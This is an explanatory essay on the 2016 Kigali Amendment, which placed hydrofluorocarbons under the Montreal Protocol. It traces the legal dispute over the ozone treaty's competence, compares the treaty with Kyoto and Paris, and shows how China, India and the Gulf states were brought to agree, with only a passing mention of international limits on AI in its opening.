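# The Kigali Amendment and the use of existing treaties for new problems, including limits on AI

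## HFCs and the two treaties that could have controlled them

The Kigali Amendment, agreed in October 2016, placed hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a family of refrigerant gases, under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. HFCs do almost nothing to the ozone layer, but they are strong greenhouse gases, and a UN climate treaty already covered them. Governments' decision to use the ozone treaty anyway raises the question of when they can use a treaty written for an old problem to deal with a new one. They had earlier left emissions from international aviation and shipping to the UN agencies for those industries, with weaker results. Some proposals for international limits on artificial intelligence (AI) would similarly use export-control arrangements, the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, or the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency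 for telecommunications.

### From CFCs to HFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came into use as refrigerants in the 1930s and later as spray-can propellants and foaming agents. They do not burn, but they are so stable that they last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. Scientists warned of this in the early 1970s. A thinner ozone layer lets more ultraviolet radiation reach the ground, which means more skin cancer and cataracts, according to *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Parties* (2026), a report by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers environmental negotiations.

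Talks under the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) led to the Vienna Convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The Protocol's first limits were modest. Under the original control article, which UNEP's *Article 2* reproduces, each party had to hold its consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 per cent from July 1998. Later meetings turned these cuts into a full phase-out and added more chemicals. The 1990 London meeting added ten more CFCs and two solvents, and the 1992 Copenhagen meeting added, among others, the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs).

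HCFCs were the chemical industry's first large substitute for CFCs. Their molecules contain hydrogen, so most of them break down before they reach the stratosphere. UNEP's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, the text adopted at Kigali, lists a tonne of HCFC-22 as destroying about 5.5 per cent as much ozone as a tonne of CFC-11. Because HCFCs still did some damage, the parties treated them as a temporary substitute and agreed to phase them out too. *Projections of hydrofluorocarbon (HFC) emissions and the resulting global warming* (Velders, Daniel and colleagues, 2022) found that by 2019 developed countries' HCFC consumption had fallen about 98 per cent from its peak in the 1990s, and developing countries' about 60 per cent from its peak in 2012. Developing countries must finish the phase-out by 2030, apart from a small allowance for servicing old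 equipment.

HFCs contain no chlorine, so they do not damage the ozone layer as CFCs and HCFCs do, and they work in much the same kinds of machine. Purohit, Höglund-Isaksson and colleagues (2020), in *Electricity savings and greenhouse gas emission reductions from global phase-down of hydrofluorocarbons*, point out that users leaving CFCs and HCFCs often had a choice between HFCs and substitutes that do much less harm to the climate, such as propane, ammonia and pressurised carbon dioxide. But because propane is flammable, ammonia is toxic, and the Protocol set no limit on HFCs before Kigali, HFCs took much of the market. The timing links their spread to the treaty, since most developing countries began to use HFCs around 2013, when the Protocol's first limits on their HCFCs took effect, as Velders and colleagues note.

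### What the switch did to the climate

Climate policy compares gases by global warming potential (GWP), the heat that a tonne of a gas traps over a set period, normally 100 years, relative to a tonne of carbon dioxide. Multiplying a gas's mass by its GWP gives its carbon dioxide equivalent, or CO2e. The amendment's tables list a GWP of 1,430 for HFC-134a, long the usual gas in car air conditioners, so half a kilogram of it counts as 715 kilograms of CO2e.

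Getting rid of CFCs under the ozone treaty was good for the climate, even with HFCs in their place. CFC-12, which HFC-134a replaced in cars, has a GWP of 10,900. But the treaty's success against HCFCs was pushing users towards gases that warm the planet more per tonne, and they were buying more tonnes every year. HCFC-22 has a GWP of 1,810. One of its main replacements in air conditioning, a blend of half HFC-32 (675) and half HFC-125 (3,500), averages about 2,090. Another, for commercial refrigeration, comes to about 3,900 on the same tables.

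UNEP's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a draft briefing note for the agreement's tenth anniversary, reports that HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year in 2016, a rate at which it doubles every five to seven years. Consumption was growing because CFCs and HCFCs were being phased out and the number of cooling appliances was steadily rising. HFCs account for only about 2 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions, according to UNEP's *Kigali*, a summary page by the Protocol's secretariat, but governments were worried about future growth.

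The draft note projects that without the amendment HFC emissions would have almost tripled, from 1.45 billion tonnes (gigatonnes, Gt) of CO2e in 2020 to 4.26 Gt in 2050. Emissions grow more slowly than consumption because most of the gas stays in equipment for years before it leaks out, and because markets eventually fill up. The projection is credited to Velders and colleagues, but their headline figures differ. They inferred emissions of about 0.8 Gt in 2019 from measurements of the air, excluding one by-product gas, HFC-23, and they cite a range of 4.0 to 5.3 Gt for 2050 without controls. Purohit and colleagues come closer to the note, with 1.1 Gt for 2015 and 4.3 Gt for 2050. Modellers therefore agree fairly well on the 2050 figure but less on the starting one. If emissions started at 0.8 Gt, the projected rise is at least fivefold.

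Velders and colleagues lowered their estimate of HFC emissions in 2050 to between 1.9 and 3.6 Gt after allowing for recent trends and existing laws in the European Union, the United States and Japan. That is still a large increase, and most of it would come from developing countries. In the model of Purohit and colleagues, China produces about a quarter of HFC emissions in 2050 and India 21 per cent. Any treaty to control HFCs therefore had to bind those two countries.

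### The ozone treaty

*The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* is a framework treaty. It commits its members to cooperate on research, monitoring and data exchange, and Article 2 contains a general duty to protect health and the environment from harmful changes to the ozone layer. The limits on chemicals are all in its companion treaty, the Montreal Protocol.

A state that has agreed to be bound by a treaty is a party to it. Signing usually only signals an intention to be bound. Ratification, the formal act of consent, binds the state, and in many countries it requires a vote in the legislature. Both ozone agreements have universal membership, with 198 parties.

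The Protocol limits production and consumption, and it defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. It mostly does not limit emissions, so governments do not have to measure leaks from millions of refrigerators. They can count what leaves a modest number of chemical plants and what crosses their borders. But a limit on new gas does nothing about the gas already inside equipment, which keeps escaping for decades. Each class of chemical has its own control article with its own dates, which made the Protocol easy to extend. By 2016 it had nine such articles, covering chemicals from CFCs to bromochloromethane.

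Developing countries have the same kind of obligation as other parties, but with later deadlines and financial help. Article 5 of the Protocol covers any developing country whose yearly consumption of the original controlled substances was below 0.3 kilograms per person. These Article 5 parties could at first delay their cuts by ten years, and they have had later deadlines than the others ever since. In 1990 the parties added the Multilateral Fund, which pays Article 5 parties the agreed extra costs of complying. The remaining countries, in practice the developed ones, are called non-Article 5 parties and pay into the fund.

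The parties can change the Protocol in two ways. An adjustment tightens the limits on a chemical already on the list. It binds every party without ratification, normally six months after formal notice. An amendment adds new chemicals or duties and binds only the parties that ratify it. HFCs were not on the list, so controlling them required an amendment.

The parties must try to settle an adjustment by consensus, with a vote as a last resort. Under the 1987 rules, a two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals concerned, which favoured the big users. The London Amendment, in the text that UNEP publishes, replaced the consumption requirement with separate majorities among Article 5 and non-Article 5 parties, so either group can block an adjustment. The parties have never used these voting rules. When a vote over committee seats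 looked possible in July 2026, Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that it would have been the first in the Protocol's history, but the parties reached consensus.

### The climate treaty

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which governments adopted in 1992, has the same two-level design. The Convention sets the aim of stabilising greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, general duties and reporting requirements, and later agreements add more specific obligations. Its drafters took the ozone treaty into account by limiting the main commitments to greenhouse gases that the Montreal Protocol does not control. CFCs and HCFCs therefore stayed under the Protocol, while HFCs, which it did not yet control, fell under the UNFCCC.

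Under the UNFCCC's guiding principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities," all countries share the duty to protect the climate, but rich countries carry more of the burden because they caused most of the problem and have more means to deal with it. The ozone treaty has a version of the same principle, but governments applied it differently.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 applied differentiated responsibilities by setting binding emission targets for industrialised countries and none for developing countries. It covered six gases or groups of gases, including HFCs, but set no separate limit for HFCs. Each country with a target had a single total in CO2e and could meet it by cutting any of the gases, so its HFC emissions could rise as long as other emissions fell. The targets also did not cover many of the countries where HFC use was growing. Velders and colleagues found that the HFC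 emissions developed countries reported to the UNFCCC for 2014 to 2018 made up only about half of the global total inferred from atmospheric measurements. They attribute the gap mainly to emissions from countries outside that reporting group, not to under-reporting.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped the division between countries with targets and countries without. Every party must submit a national pledge, renew it every five years and report on progress. Each government decides what to pledge, including which gases to cover, and the agreement does not oblige it to achieve the pledge. Unlike Kyoto, Paris required pledges from China and India, but it did not require either country to cut HFCs.

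| | Montreal Protocol (1987) | Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Paris Agreement (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Listed chemicals, class by class | Total emissions of six greenhouse gases or groups of gases | Whatever each national pledge covers |
| How | Dated limits on production and consumption | One emission target per country, in CO2e | Pledges that governments set themselves, with reporting and review |
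| Whom it binds | All parties, to numerical limits | Industrialised countries, to numerical targets | All parties, to submit and update a pledge |
| Developing countries | The same kind of limits, later, with costs paid from a dedicated fund | No targets | Own pledges, more latitude, separate climate finance |

UNEP argues in a draft note that the Montreal model of limiting production suited HFCs better than the climate treaties' control of emissions, because substitutes already existed for many uses. The point is fair, though UNEP runs the ozone secretariat and is hardly neutral. Limits on production work when a few firms make the product and customers can buy something else, which was true of HFCs in 2016 but not of carbon dioxide from burning coal. Some governments disputed that the ozone treaty had the legal power to regulate a gas that does not harm the ozone layer, and UNEP's argument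 about methods does not show that it did.

### Attaching a problem to a host treaty

The Kigali Amendment adds HFCs to the substances controlled under the Montreal Protocol. Parties that ratify it commit to cutting production and consumption in steps, by 80 to 85 per cent from a baseline. Developed countries start first, and the last developing countries finish in 2047. The amendment entered into force on 1 January 2019, and 173 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified it by July 2026. Under Article III of the amendment, countries keep any HFC commitments they have under the UNFCCC and the Kyoto Protocol.

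At Kigali, governments used attachment, which means placing a new problem under a treaty or body that was not made for it. The existing treaty or body is the host. Its text, meetings, staff, expert panels, money, reporting forms and working habits together make up a regime. Attachment is appealing because it provides a working regime ready-made, whereas a new one is expensive to build and slow to earn trust.

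Governments can attach a problem by amending the host treaty, as they did with HFCs. They can also do it by a decision of the host's members, by delegating the problem to an existing agency, or by reading the existing text more broadly. By whichever route, the work falls into five steps:

1. Establish that the host has legal power over the new problem.
2. Win over the states that can block the change.
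3. Write the controls: what the parties must limit, from what baseline and by when.
4. Connect the controls to the host's fund, its experts and its procedure for parties that fail to comply.
5. Judge the results, against what would have happened anyway and against problems that governments sent elsewhere.

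## Whether the ozone treaty had the legal power to control HFCs

Micronesia and Mauritius proposed adding HFCs to the Montreal Protocol in 2009. The United States, Canada and Mexico followed with a joint submission, which the ozone secretariat circulated in UNEP's *Draft decisions and proposed amendments to the Montreal Protocol*. The parties then disagreed for six years over whether to open formal talks, because several governments held that an ozone treaty had no power over gases that do not deplete ozone.

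Attaching a new problem to an existing treaty starts with the question of legal power, which lawyers call competence. If the members want to act under the treaty as it stands, its text must cover the new problem. If they are willing to amend it, they can add the words they need, and the old text matters mainly as evidence of what they have agreed to so far.

A court was unlikely to decide whether the ozone treaty could control HFCs, so governments had to agree on the answer among themselves. Under Article 11 of the Vienna Convention, reprinted in *The Ozone Treaties*, one party can take another to arbitration or the International Court of Justice only if both have accepted that in advance. Otherwise, a conciliation commission can recommend a solution but cannot impose one. *The Non-Carbon and Non-UNFCCC Agendas* (Wold, Hunter and Powers, 2013), a draft chapter of a law-school casebook, points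 out that no body settles conflicts between treaties either.

### The case against

India, China and Brazil led the opposition in the early years, and Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states continued it into 2015. Both sides argued at length at a meeting in Bali in November 2011. Wold and colleagues reprint the debate from the official report, which does not name most of the speakers.

Much of the treaty text supported the objectors. The Protocol's full title refers to substances that deplete the ozone layer, and its preamble sets the aim of controlling and finally eliminating those substances. The general duty in Article 2 of the Vienna Convention, as printed in *The Ozone Treaties* (2025), concerns human activities that "modify or are likely to modify the ozone layer." The US government, which wanted the amendment, conceded in *Recent International Developments Under the Montreal Protocol*,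 a web page of its Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), that HFCs pose no threat to stratospheric ozone. HFCs even fit the Convention's definition of "alternative substances", chemicals that reduce or avoid harm to the ozone layer, and so were part of the remedy for ozone depletion.

The Kyoto Protocol also already covered HFCs. Some delegates in Bali accepted that the Multilateral Fund could help developing countries choose substitutes that do less harm to the climate, but said the Montreal Protocol could go no further without a request from the UNFCCC.

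One delegate also objected to how the amendment would divide the burdens, arguing that it would place new duties on every party, whereas Kyoto required only developed countries to cut HFCs. On this view, developing countries should act voluntarily, in ways that suited their circumstances, with money and technology from abroad. Governments that had avoided numerical targets in the climate talks had reason to worry that if another treaty set a binding limit on one greenhouse gas, richer countries could try the same with the next. Wold and colleagues ask their students where this would end, and whether the parties could add perfluorocarbons and sulphur hexafluoride, which are on Kyoto's list, or nitrogen trifluoride, which has no connection with ozone. Other delegates in Bali credited the Protocol's success to its clear focus on ozone and feared that a wider agenda would put that success at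 risk.

Only the argument from the text is a claim about legal power. No rule required a request from the UNFCCC. Under Article 16 of the Vienna Convention, only a protocol's parties make decisions about it, and the climate treaty's bodies have no authority over the parties to other treaties. Kyoto set no HFC target for developing countries, but it did not forbid them to accept one under another treaty, so a government could comply with both. The complaint about burdens was reasonable, but it concerned fairness, which later deadlines and more money could address. Those measures could not have made up for a lack of legal power. The worries about precedent and lost focus were reasons for the parties not to use a power, whether or not they had it.

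### What the ozone texts allowed

Supporters of the amendment had texts of their own, and these vary a lot in how much they prove.

The Convention defines "adverse effects" as harmful changes in the physical environment or living things, "including changes in climate", but the duty in Article 2 covers only adverse effects that result from changes to the ozone layer. HFCs do not cause warming in that way. *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol* (1993), a fact sheet printed in Samoa long before the dispute, states that the ozone treaties do not directly address climate change, though the definition of adverse effects includes it. Annex I to the Convention lists carbon dioxide and methane among the gases that may alter the ozone layer, because carbon dioxide changes the temperature of the atmosphere and so affects ozone. A reading that counted indirect links of this kind would be too broad,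 since the ozone treaty would then cover most greenhouse gases.

In Bali, the United States relied on Article 2(2)(b), which requires parties to "co-operate in harmonizing appropriate policies". The ozone secretariat had explained the argument in a note for the same meeting, which Wold and colleagues quote. The note argued that parties phasing out CFCs and HCFCs could harmonise that effort by agreeing on what users should move to, and could agree to skip HFCs and go straight to other substitutes.

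This reading is fair but narrow. Article 2(2)(b) asks governments to harmonise policies on activities that damage the ozone layer. Guiding a factory's switch from an HCFC to propane is part of such a policy. A cap on all uses of HFCs that lasts for decades after the last HCFC plant has closed is much harder to describe that way.

The Protocol's preamble has the same limit. In it, the parties say they are "conscious of the potential climatic effects of emissions of these substances", meaning substances that deplete ozone.

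The parties' later decisions helped the supporters more. In 1994 the parties asked their expert panels to consider the total warming effect of substitutes. In 2007, when they brought forward the phase-out of HCFCs, they encouraged one another to choose replacements that do less harm to the climate and told the Multilateral Fund's committee to favour projects that used them. They took that decision by consensus, so India, China and Brazil had accepted it too. After that, it was difficult to argue that the climate effects of substitutes were outside the Protocol's scope. Still, encouraging parties to choose less harmful substitutes is much weaker than limiting HFCs.

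Supporters also argued that the ozone regime should deal with a problem it had created. The American delegate in Bali said that industry was introducing HFCs almost exclusively to replace ozone-depleting substances, and that the parties had to address a harm that came directly from carrying out the Protocol. Several delegates found it contradictory that measures under the Protocol could worsen climate change, yet the parties could respond only through another treaty with largely the same members. The law-journal article *The Montreal protocol must act to prevent global climate change* goes further and treats control of HFCs as the next step in fulfilling the Protocol's existing mandate.

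That last claim goes too far, because causing a problem does not give a treaty's members legal power over it. But the argument answers the worry about precedent well. According to EPA's *Summary* (2015) of that year's North American proposal, HFCs were mainly replacements for chemicals that the Protocol was phasing out. Nitrogen trifluoride was not such a replacement. Governments could therefore justify including HFCs on the ground that the Protocol had created the market for them, without having to include every greenhouse gas.

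The best legal basis for controlling HFCs is the Protocol's wording. It defines a "controlled substance" as a substance listed in one of its annexes, without mentioning ozone. Article 2(10) lets the parties decide, by the amendment procedure, whether "any substances" should be added to an annex and what limits should apply. Wold and colleagues conclude from the definition that nothing in the Protocol confines it to ozone-depleting substances, and they report that most people who have examined the question agree. An objector could fairly reply that "any substances" has to be read together with the treaty's title and purpose.

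But that reply only matters for action under the existing text. Under general treaty law, the parties to a treaty can amend it by agreement, including to widen its purpose. The secretariat likewise advised in 2011 that the parties could amend either the Convention or the Protocol to phase down HFCs. Every party to the Protocol must also belong to the Convention, so no outside state would lose rights by the change. The objectors were right that HFCs fell outside the Protocol's mandate before Kigali, but wrong to treat this as a legal bar to an amendment.

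### Gases "not controlled by the Montreal Protocol"

The UNFCCC's main commitments cover only greenhouse gases "not controlled by the Montreal Protocol", and much of the Kyoto Protocol uses the same words. This raised a separate difficulty, because objectors could argue that the phrase had settled which treaties covered which gases, leaving ozone-depleting gases to the Montreal Protocol and all others, including HFCs, to the climate treaties.

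The drafting history does not support them. According to Wold and colleagues, the United States wanted the UNFCCC to cover CFCs. Other governments refused, because industrialised countries would then have earned credit for cuts they had already promised under the ozone treaty, and could have let their other emissions rise. Negotiators included the phrase to stop countries counting the same cut twice. It does not specify which gases the Montreal parties may control, and it presupposes that they will control some greenhouse gases.

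The text does not make clear whether the phrase means the gases that the Protocol controlled in 1992 or the gases that it controls at any given time. On the second reading, HFCs would have dropped out of the climate treaty's commitments as soon as the Protocol began to control them. Developed countries could then have stopped reporting HFC emissions to the UNFCCC, and they would no longer have owed developing countries their climate-treaty duties on these gases. The parties could fix this legal problem with one sentence.

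### Limits on production and accounts of emissions

Supporters made a practical case as well as a legal one. In Bali they said that the climate talks were much broader and more complex, that attempts to raise HFCs in them had failed, and that the climate treaties dealt with emissions, not production or consumption. The Institute for Governance and Sustainable Development, an advocacy group that campaigned for the amendment, added in *Why phase down HFCs under the Montreal Protocol?* (2014) that a phase-down under the ozone treaty would take one item off a crowded climate agenda.

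HFCs suit a limit on production because the quantities are small and each tonne has a large effect. *Cutting HFCs under the Montreal Protocol* (2016), a post on the American law schools' blog Legal Planet, puts the volume of HFC emissions at about one hundred-thousandth that of carbon dioxide, with each unit roughly a thousand times as powerful. That is a few hundred thousand tonnes a year, little enough to track at factories and borders.

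The two methods also count the gas at different times. Suppose a factory fills an air conditioner with 2 kilograms of the HFC-32 and HFC-125 blend, which has a GWP of about 2,090, so the charge equals 4.2 tonnes of CO2e. Under a limit on production and consumption, all of it counts in the year a plant makes the gas or a trader imports it. Under an emissions account, if the machine leaks 5 per cent of its charge a year, the country records about 0.2 tonnes in the first year and most of the rest when someone scraps the machine a decade or more later. By then the government can do little except try to recover the gas. An emissions target therefore has very little influence on the choice of refrigerant, even though that choice fixes emissions for many years.

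The climate treaties' record with another HFC gave the supporters an example. HFC-23 is a very strong greenhouse gas and an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22. Under Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism, developed countries could meet part of their targets by paying for emission cuts in developing countries, and destroying HFC-23 was an extremely cheap way to make those cuts. By June 2012, according to Wold and colleagues, 19 HFC-23 projects had earned 414 million of the scheme's 959 million credits. CDM Watch, a campaign group, found from the plants' own monitoring reports that most plants produced HFC-23 at or just above the highest rate that could earn credits. In the two reporting periods when plants had used up their allowance and could earn no more credits, their rates were significantly lower. Both findings suggest that some owners were making extra waste gas to be paid for destroying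 it, though two periods are thin evidence.

This failure came from paying for cuts measured against a generous starting point, and it does not show that counting emissions cannot work. The Kigali Amendment itself relies on counting emissions for HFC-23, a by-product that nobody makes for sale in any quantity, so a limit on sales would miss it. The *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, as published by the British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (2024), requires parties to destroy the gas "to the extent practicable" and report emissions for each facility. Governments can count emissions from a few dozen chemical plants far more easily than leaks from appliances.

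All this made the Montreal Protocol the better tool for controlling most HFCs, but it did not give the parties any legal power they lacked. Some objectors accepted the choice of treaty but did not want to be bound by it.

### Why a vote was no way round the objectors

Supporters could in theory have outvoted the opposition. Any party may propose an amendment, and the secretariat must circulate the text at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. As with an adjustment, a vote is the last resort. Under UNEP's *Article 9*, two-thirds of the parties present and voting can then amend a protocol, not counting abstentions. Developing and developed countries vote as separate blocs on an adjustment but not on an amendment, so neither group can veto an amendment.

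If all 197 parties of 2016 had voted, an amendment would have needed 132 votes for a two-thirds majority. Among the 142 countries represented at Kigali, it would have needed 95. According to the EPA page, a declaration in favour of action on HFCs had 41 signatures in 2009, 91 in 2010 and 108 by November 2011. Signing a declaration is much easier than voting for binding cuts, but a two-thirds majority was at least conceivable.

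Putting the amendment to a vote would have achieved little, because China and India could have declined to ratify it, and the phase-down would have missed nearly half of the emissions projected for 2050. Many parties also valued their record of never having voted. The parties had once considered whether to speed up the amendment procedure and agreed, in UNEP's *Decision III/3*, that there was no need.

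The objectors could also stop the amendment much more easily by blocking talks than by voting against it. The parties do their detailed bargaining in contact groups, which they customarily set up by consensus. In Bali the American delegate asked for one, and opponents answered that, without a legal basis, there was nothing to discuss. *Montreal Protocol* (Skačanová 2012), a trade-press report, describes how opponents blocked the talks there and how the sponsors resubmitted their proposals the following May. The argument about competence therefore served mainly as a procedural objection, and a few governments could prevent detailed bargaining over HFCs by continuing to make it, whether or not it was correct.

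### How the parties closed the dispute

At Dubai in November 2015, the parties agreed to a contact group and a plan to negotiate an amendment in 2016. By the time they met in Kigali, UNEP had merged four proposals from 41 parties into a single text. One of the four came from India, which had earlier argued that HFCs did not belong in the ozone treaty. India probably would not have drafted an amendment to cover HFCs if it believed the Protocol could not legally do so.

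On the last full day of the meeting, delegates discussed how the amendment would relate to the climate treaties. According to IISD's *Montreal Protocol MOP 28* (2016), the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's account, Saudi Arabia asked for a specific reference to the UNFCCC, and India wanted a statement that the amendment would add no obligations under Kyoto. The United States and Micronesia offered similar wording, and the delegates left the drafting to their lawyers. The result was Article III, under which the amendment is "not intended to have the effect of excepting hydrofluorocarbons" from commitments in certain articles of the two climate treaties.

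The clause names Articles 4 and 12 of the UNFCCC and Articles 2, 5, 7 and 10 of Kyoto because they contain the phrase about gases not controlled by the Montreal Protocol. It omits Article 3 of Kyoto, which sets emission targets, because that article applies to a list of gases that names HFCs and does not depend on the phrase. The clause states an intention because the parties to the ozone treaty could not amend the climate treaties at Kigali. It keeps HFCs under both regimes, with the ozone treaty limiting production and the climate treaties requiring countries to report emissions. One drawback is that a government whose climate pledge covers HFCs can now count the same cut under both, which the UNFCCC's drafters had tried to prevent for CFCs in 1992.

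The parties never agreed on why the ozone treaty had the power to control HFCs. The United States proposed a line for the preamble about the climate effects of moving away from ozone-depleting substances, but withdrew it when other delegates asked questions. In the final session Russia, speaking also for Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, repeated that HFCs do not harm the ozone layer and fall outside the Protocol's mandate. It said this while asking for contributions to the Multilateral Fund for HFC work to be voluntary. The European Union refused, and the five countries dropped the request on condition that the meeting's report included their statement. The parties then adopted the amendment by consensus, under the ordinary procedure of Article 9.

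## How the opposing governments were brought to agree

China, India and the Gulf states accepted the Kigali Amendment in 2016 after years of blocking talks on it. These governments' legal argument was no weaker by then, but Chinese manufacturers faced limits on HFCs in their main export markets, and India and the Gulf states had obtained later deadlines and a promise of money.

### Who stood to lose from a phase-down

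Chinese chemical producers had the most to lose. Hart (2013), in *China's Shifting Stance on Hydrofluorocarbons*, explains that China's state-owned chemical companies invested heavily in HFCs after China agreed to give up HCFCs, and that the investment had only just begun to pay off. One of them, Sinochem Lantian, dominated the Chinese market for HFC-134a, and its profits from that gas and similar substitutes rose 48 per cent between 2010 and 2011. Owners cannot convert HFC plants to make replacement chemicals, so a phase-down would shorten the working life of new factories. Industry representatives regularly attended the Protocol's meetings, and in July 2012 they formally objected to any discussion of HFCs there.

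DuPont and Honeywell in the United States and Daikin in Japan were the main makers of replacement chemicals, and Arkema in France was entering the market. They held patents on the newest refrigerants, hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), which break down in the air within days or weeks and so barely warm the climate. A phase-down would push customers from a cheap gas that Chinese and Indian factories made in bulk to a more expensive one that foreign firms controlled. Chinese delegates complained about the price and availability of substitutes, and India wanted the Multilateral Fund to pay for patents.

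The Gulf states doubted that the substitutes would work in their climate. An air conditioner pushes heat out into the surrounding air, which takes more energy and higher pressure on a hotter day. At Kigali, the United Arab Emirates still warned that hot countries had too few suitable substitutes.

Producers in India and China also earned carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, and IGSD reported in 2009 that both countries had made large profits by selling these credits in Europe. A treaty that required factories to destroy the gas would have ended that trade. In May 2013 the European Union stopped accepting the credits in its emissions trading system, which closed their main market. After that, plant owners had to bear the cost of destroying the gas, and a treaty with a fund that might cover it became more attractive. At Kigali China suggested controls on HFC-23 from 2020, and the parties made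 the cost of reducing these emissions eligible for the Fund. China's change of position came a month after the European ban, but Hart does not list the credits among its reasons, so their loss may have mattered less than the threat to exports.

### From the islands' proposal to the US–China understanding

Micronesia and Mauritius, which made the first proposal, are small island states exposed to rising seas, and neither produces HFCs. Their text combined a phase-down of HFCs with the destruction of old ozone-depleting gas in equipment and stockpiles. The proposal dominated the working group's meeting in July 2009, according to IISD (2009). The Europeans at first wanted to wait for the climate talks due to end that December. The islands had little power to persuade other governments, but they had put HFCs on the agenda, and opponents had to keep rejecting their proposal.

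The parties discussed the North American proposal at their annual meetings from 2010. It added the backing of a large HFC producer that was also a major contributor to the Multilateral Fund. The proposal covered every country, included money for those eligible for the Fund, and left HFC emissions reporting under the climate treaties unchanged. By mid-2013 Hart counted more than 110 other countries in favour.

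In June 2013 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping met at the Sunnylands estate in California and agreed to phase down HFCs by means that included "the expertise and institutions of the Montreal Protocol". The agreement, published in full in the White House's *United States and China Agree to Work Together on Phase Down* (2013), left the accounting and reporting of emissions with the climate treaties. Until then, China had opposed every attempt to deal with HFCs under the Montreal Protocol.

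Hart gives two reasons for the change. The first is that the United States, Japan and Europe were all discussing national limits on HFCs, so Chinese exporters of air conditioners would have to meet new standards whatever China did at home. A single international timetable would be easier to plan around than several national ones. The second is that the balance of power inside the Chinese government had shifted. The environment ministry led the delegation to the ozone meetings, but it was politically weak and had no authority over HFCs at home. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the powerful economic planning agency, had that authority because it ran climate policy, but it had been unwilling to support action in a forum where the ministry represented China. After the cabinet told the NDRC to control HFC emissions, the NDRC began warning the chemical companies that they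 could not keep refusing to discuss a phase-down. In Hart's account, mentioning the climate treaties at Sunnylands was the only way to win the NDRC's support.

Obama and Xi met again that September and backed a contact group that could discuss an amendment, according to the White House's *United States and China Reach Agreement on Phase Down of HFCs*. The Group of Twenty (G20) large economies endorsed the use of the ozone treaty's institutions in nearly the same words as the Sunnylands text. Cooling Post, a trade news site, lists India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia among the signatories. Signing committed them to little, because the G20 text contained neither a date nor an amendment. When the parties to the Protocol met in Bangkok a few weeks later, they again failed to agree on the amendment proposals.

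### India's proposal and the Dubai pathway

India had a stronger claim to delay than China because it used far less HFC per person. *Down To Earth*, an Indian environmental magazine, cites a 2014 industry study that put yearly use at about 470 grams per person in developed countries, 117 in China and 17 in India. In *Ozone-smart, climate-cool*, Narain, an Indian environmentalist, listed HFCs alongside trade rules and patents as one of the big disputes between India and the United States.

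Obama raised the matter directly with Narendra Modi, India's new prime minister. At their first summit, in September 2014, they agreed that their countries needed to use the ozone treaty's institutions, and they promised an urgent meeting of an existing joint task force on the safety, cost and commercial availability of substitutes (White House, *Joint Statement by President Obama and Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India*, 2014). In January 2015 they promised "concrete progress in the Montreal Protocol this year" (IGSD, *Obama, Modi Agree to “Concrete Progress This Year” to Reduce HFCs*, 2015). In March all 54 African parties publicly backed using the ozone treaty, which made it harder for India to present its opposition as the view of developing countries.

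India submitted its own amendment in April 2015. It proposed that developing countries stop the growth of their HFC use in 2031 and cut it to 15 per cent of the baseline by 2050, with the baseline set at their average use in 2028 to 2030. A later baseline gives a larger allowance to a country whose use is growing. If use grows by 10 per cent a year from 2015, it reaches about 1.8 times the 2015 level by 2021, 2.6 times by 2025 and 3.8 times by 2029, so a 2029 baseline gives a country more than twice the starting allowance of a 2021 baseline.

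India also wanted developed countries to pay "full conversion costs". India's definition, in UNEP's *Updated consolidation of the amendment proposals submitted by parties* (2016), includes patents, research, new buildings and the profit a firm loses when it closes a plant. Carbon Pulse ran the headline *India in HFC talks U-turn but “asking for a lot”, say experts* (2015). Even so, India was now bargaining over dates and money.

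That left the Gulf states as the main obstacle to formal talks. The talks finally opened under the Dubai pathway, a plan the parties adopted in November 2015 that added extra meetings in 2016. Governments would first work through a list of practical difficulties, such as money, safety, patents and hot climates, and only then negotiate the text of an amendment. Birmpili (2018), in *Montreal Protocol at 30*, credits this order with much of the later progress. She helped run the talks as the ozone treaty's executive secretary, so her view is not independent. Her secretariat also held informal workshops with professional mediators, where delegates could discuss options without committing their governments. The first result came in Geneva in April 2016, when the parties agreed in principle to an exemption for countries with very hot climates.

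### What the four proposals would have cost

When the parties met in Vienna in July 2016, they had four proposals to consider, from North America, the European Union, India and a group of island states. They finished their list of solutions there and began to negotiate dates. More than 100 countries wanted developing countries to stop the growth of HFC use by 2021, China suggested 2025 or 2026, and India stayed with 2031, according to Firstpost's *India should take lead in amending Montreal Protocol*.

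India argued that a slower phase-down would be cheaper for developing countries, citing a study by an Indian think tank. Down To Earth's *What is the relationship between cost and ambition* recounts that this prompted the United States and Canada to ask for a comparison. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), the Protocol's standing panel on substitutes and their cost, made the comparison and presented its results on the first day in Kigali. IISD reports the figures for developing countries. The last column divides the cost by the emissions avoided.

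| Proposal | Emissions avoided by 2050 (million tonnes CO2e) | Cost to the Multilateral Fund (US$ billion) | Cost per tonne (US cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American | 75,850 | 3.4–5.3 | 5–7 |
| Island states | 74,890 | 4.6–7.0 | 6–9 |
| European Union | 53,260 | 5.6–8.5 | 10–16 |
| Indian | 26,130 | 9.3–14.2 | 36–54 |

India's proposal would have avoided about a third as much as the North American one and cost the Fund nearly three times as much, probably because developing countries would have kept building factories that use HFCs until about 2030, and the Fund would then have had to pay to convert them. IGSD similarly argued for starting early because developing countries had only begun to replace HCFCs, so many firms could skip HFCs and pay for one conversion instead of two.

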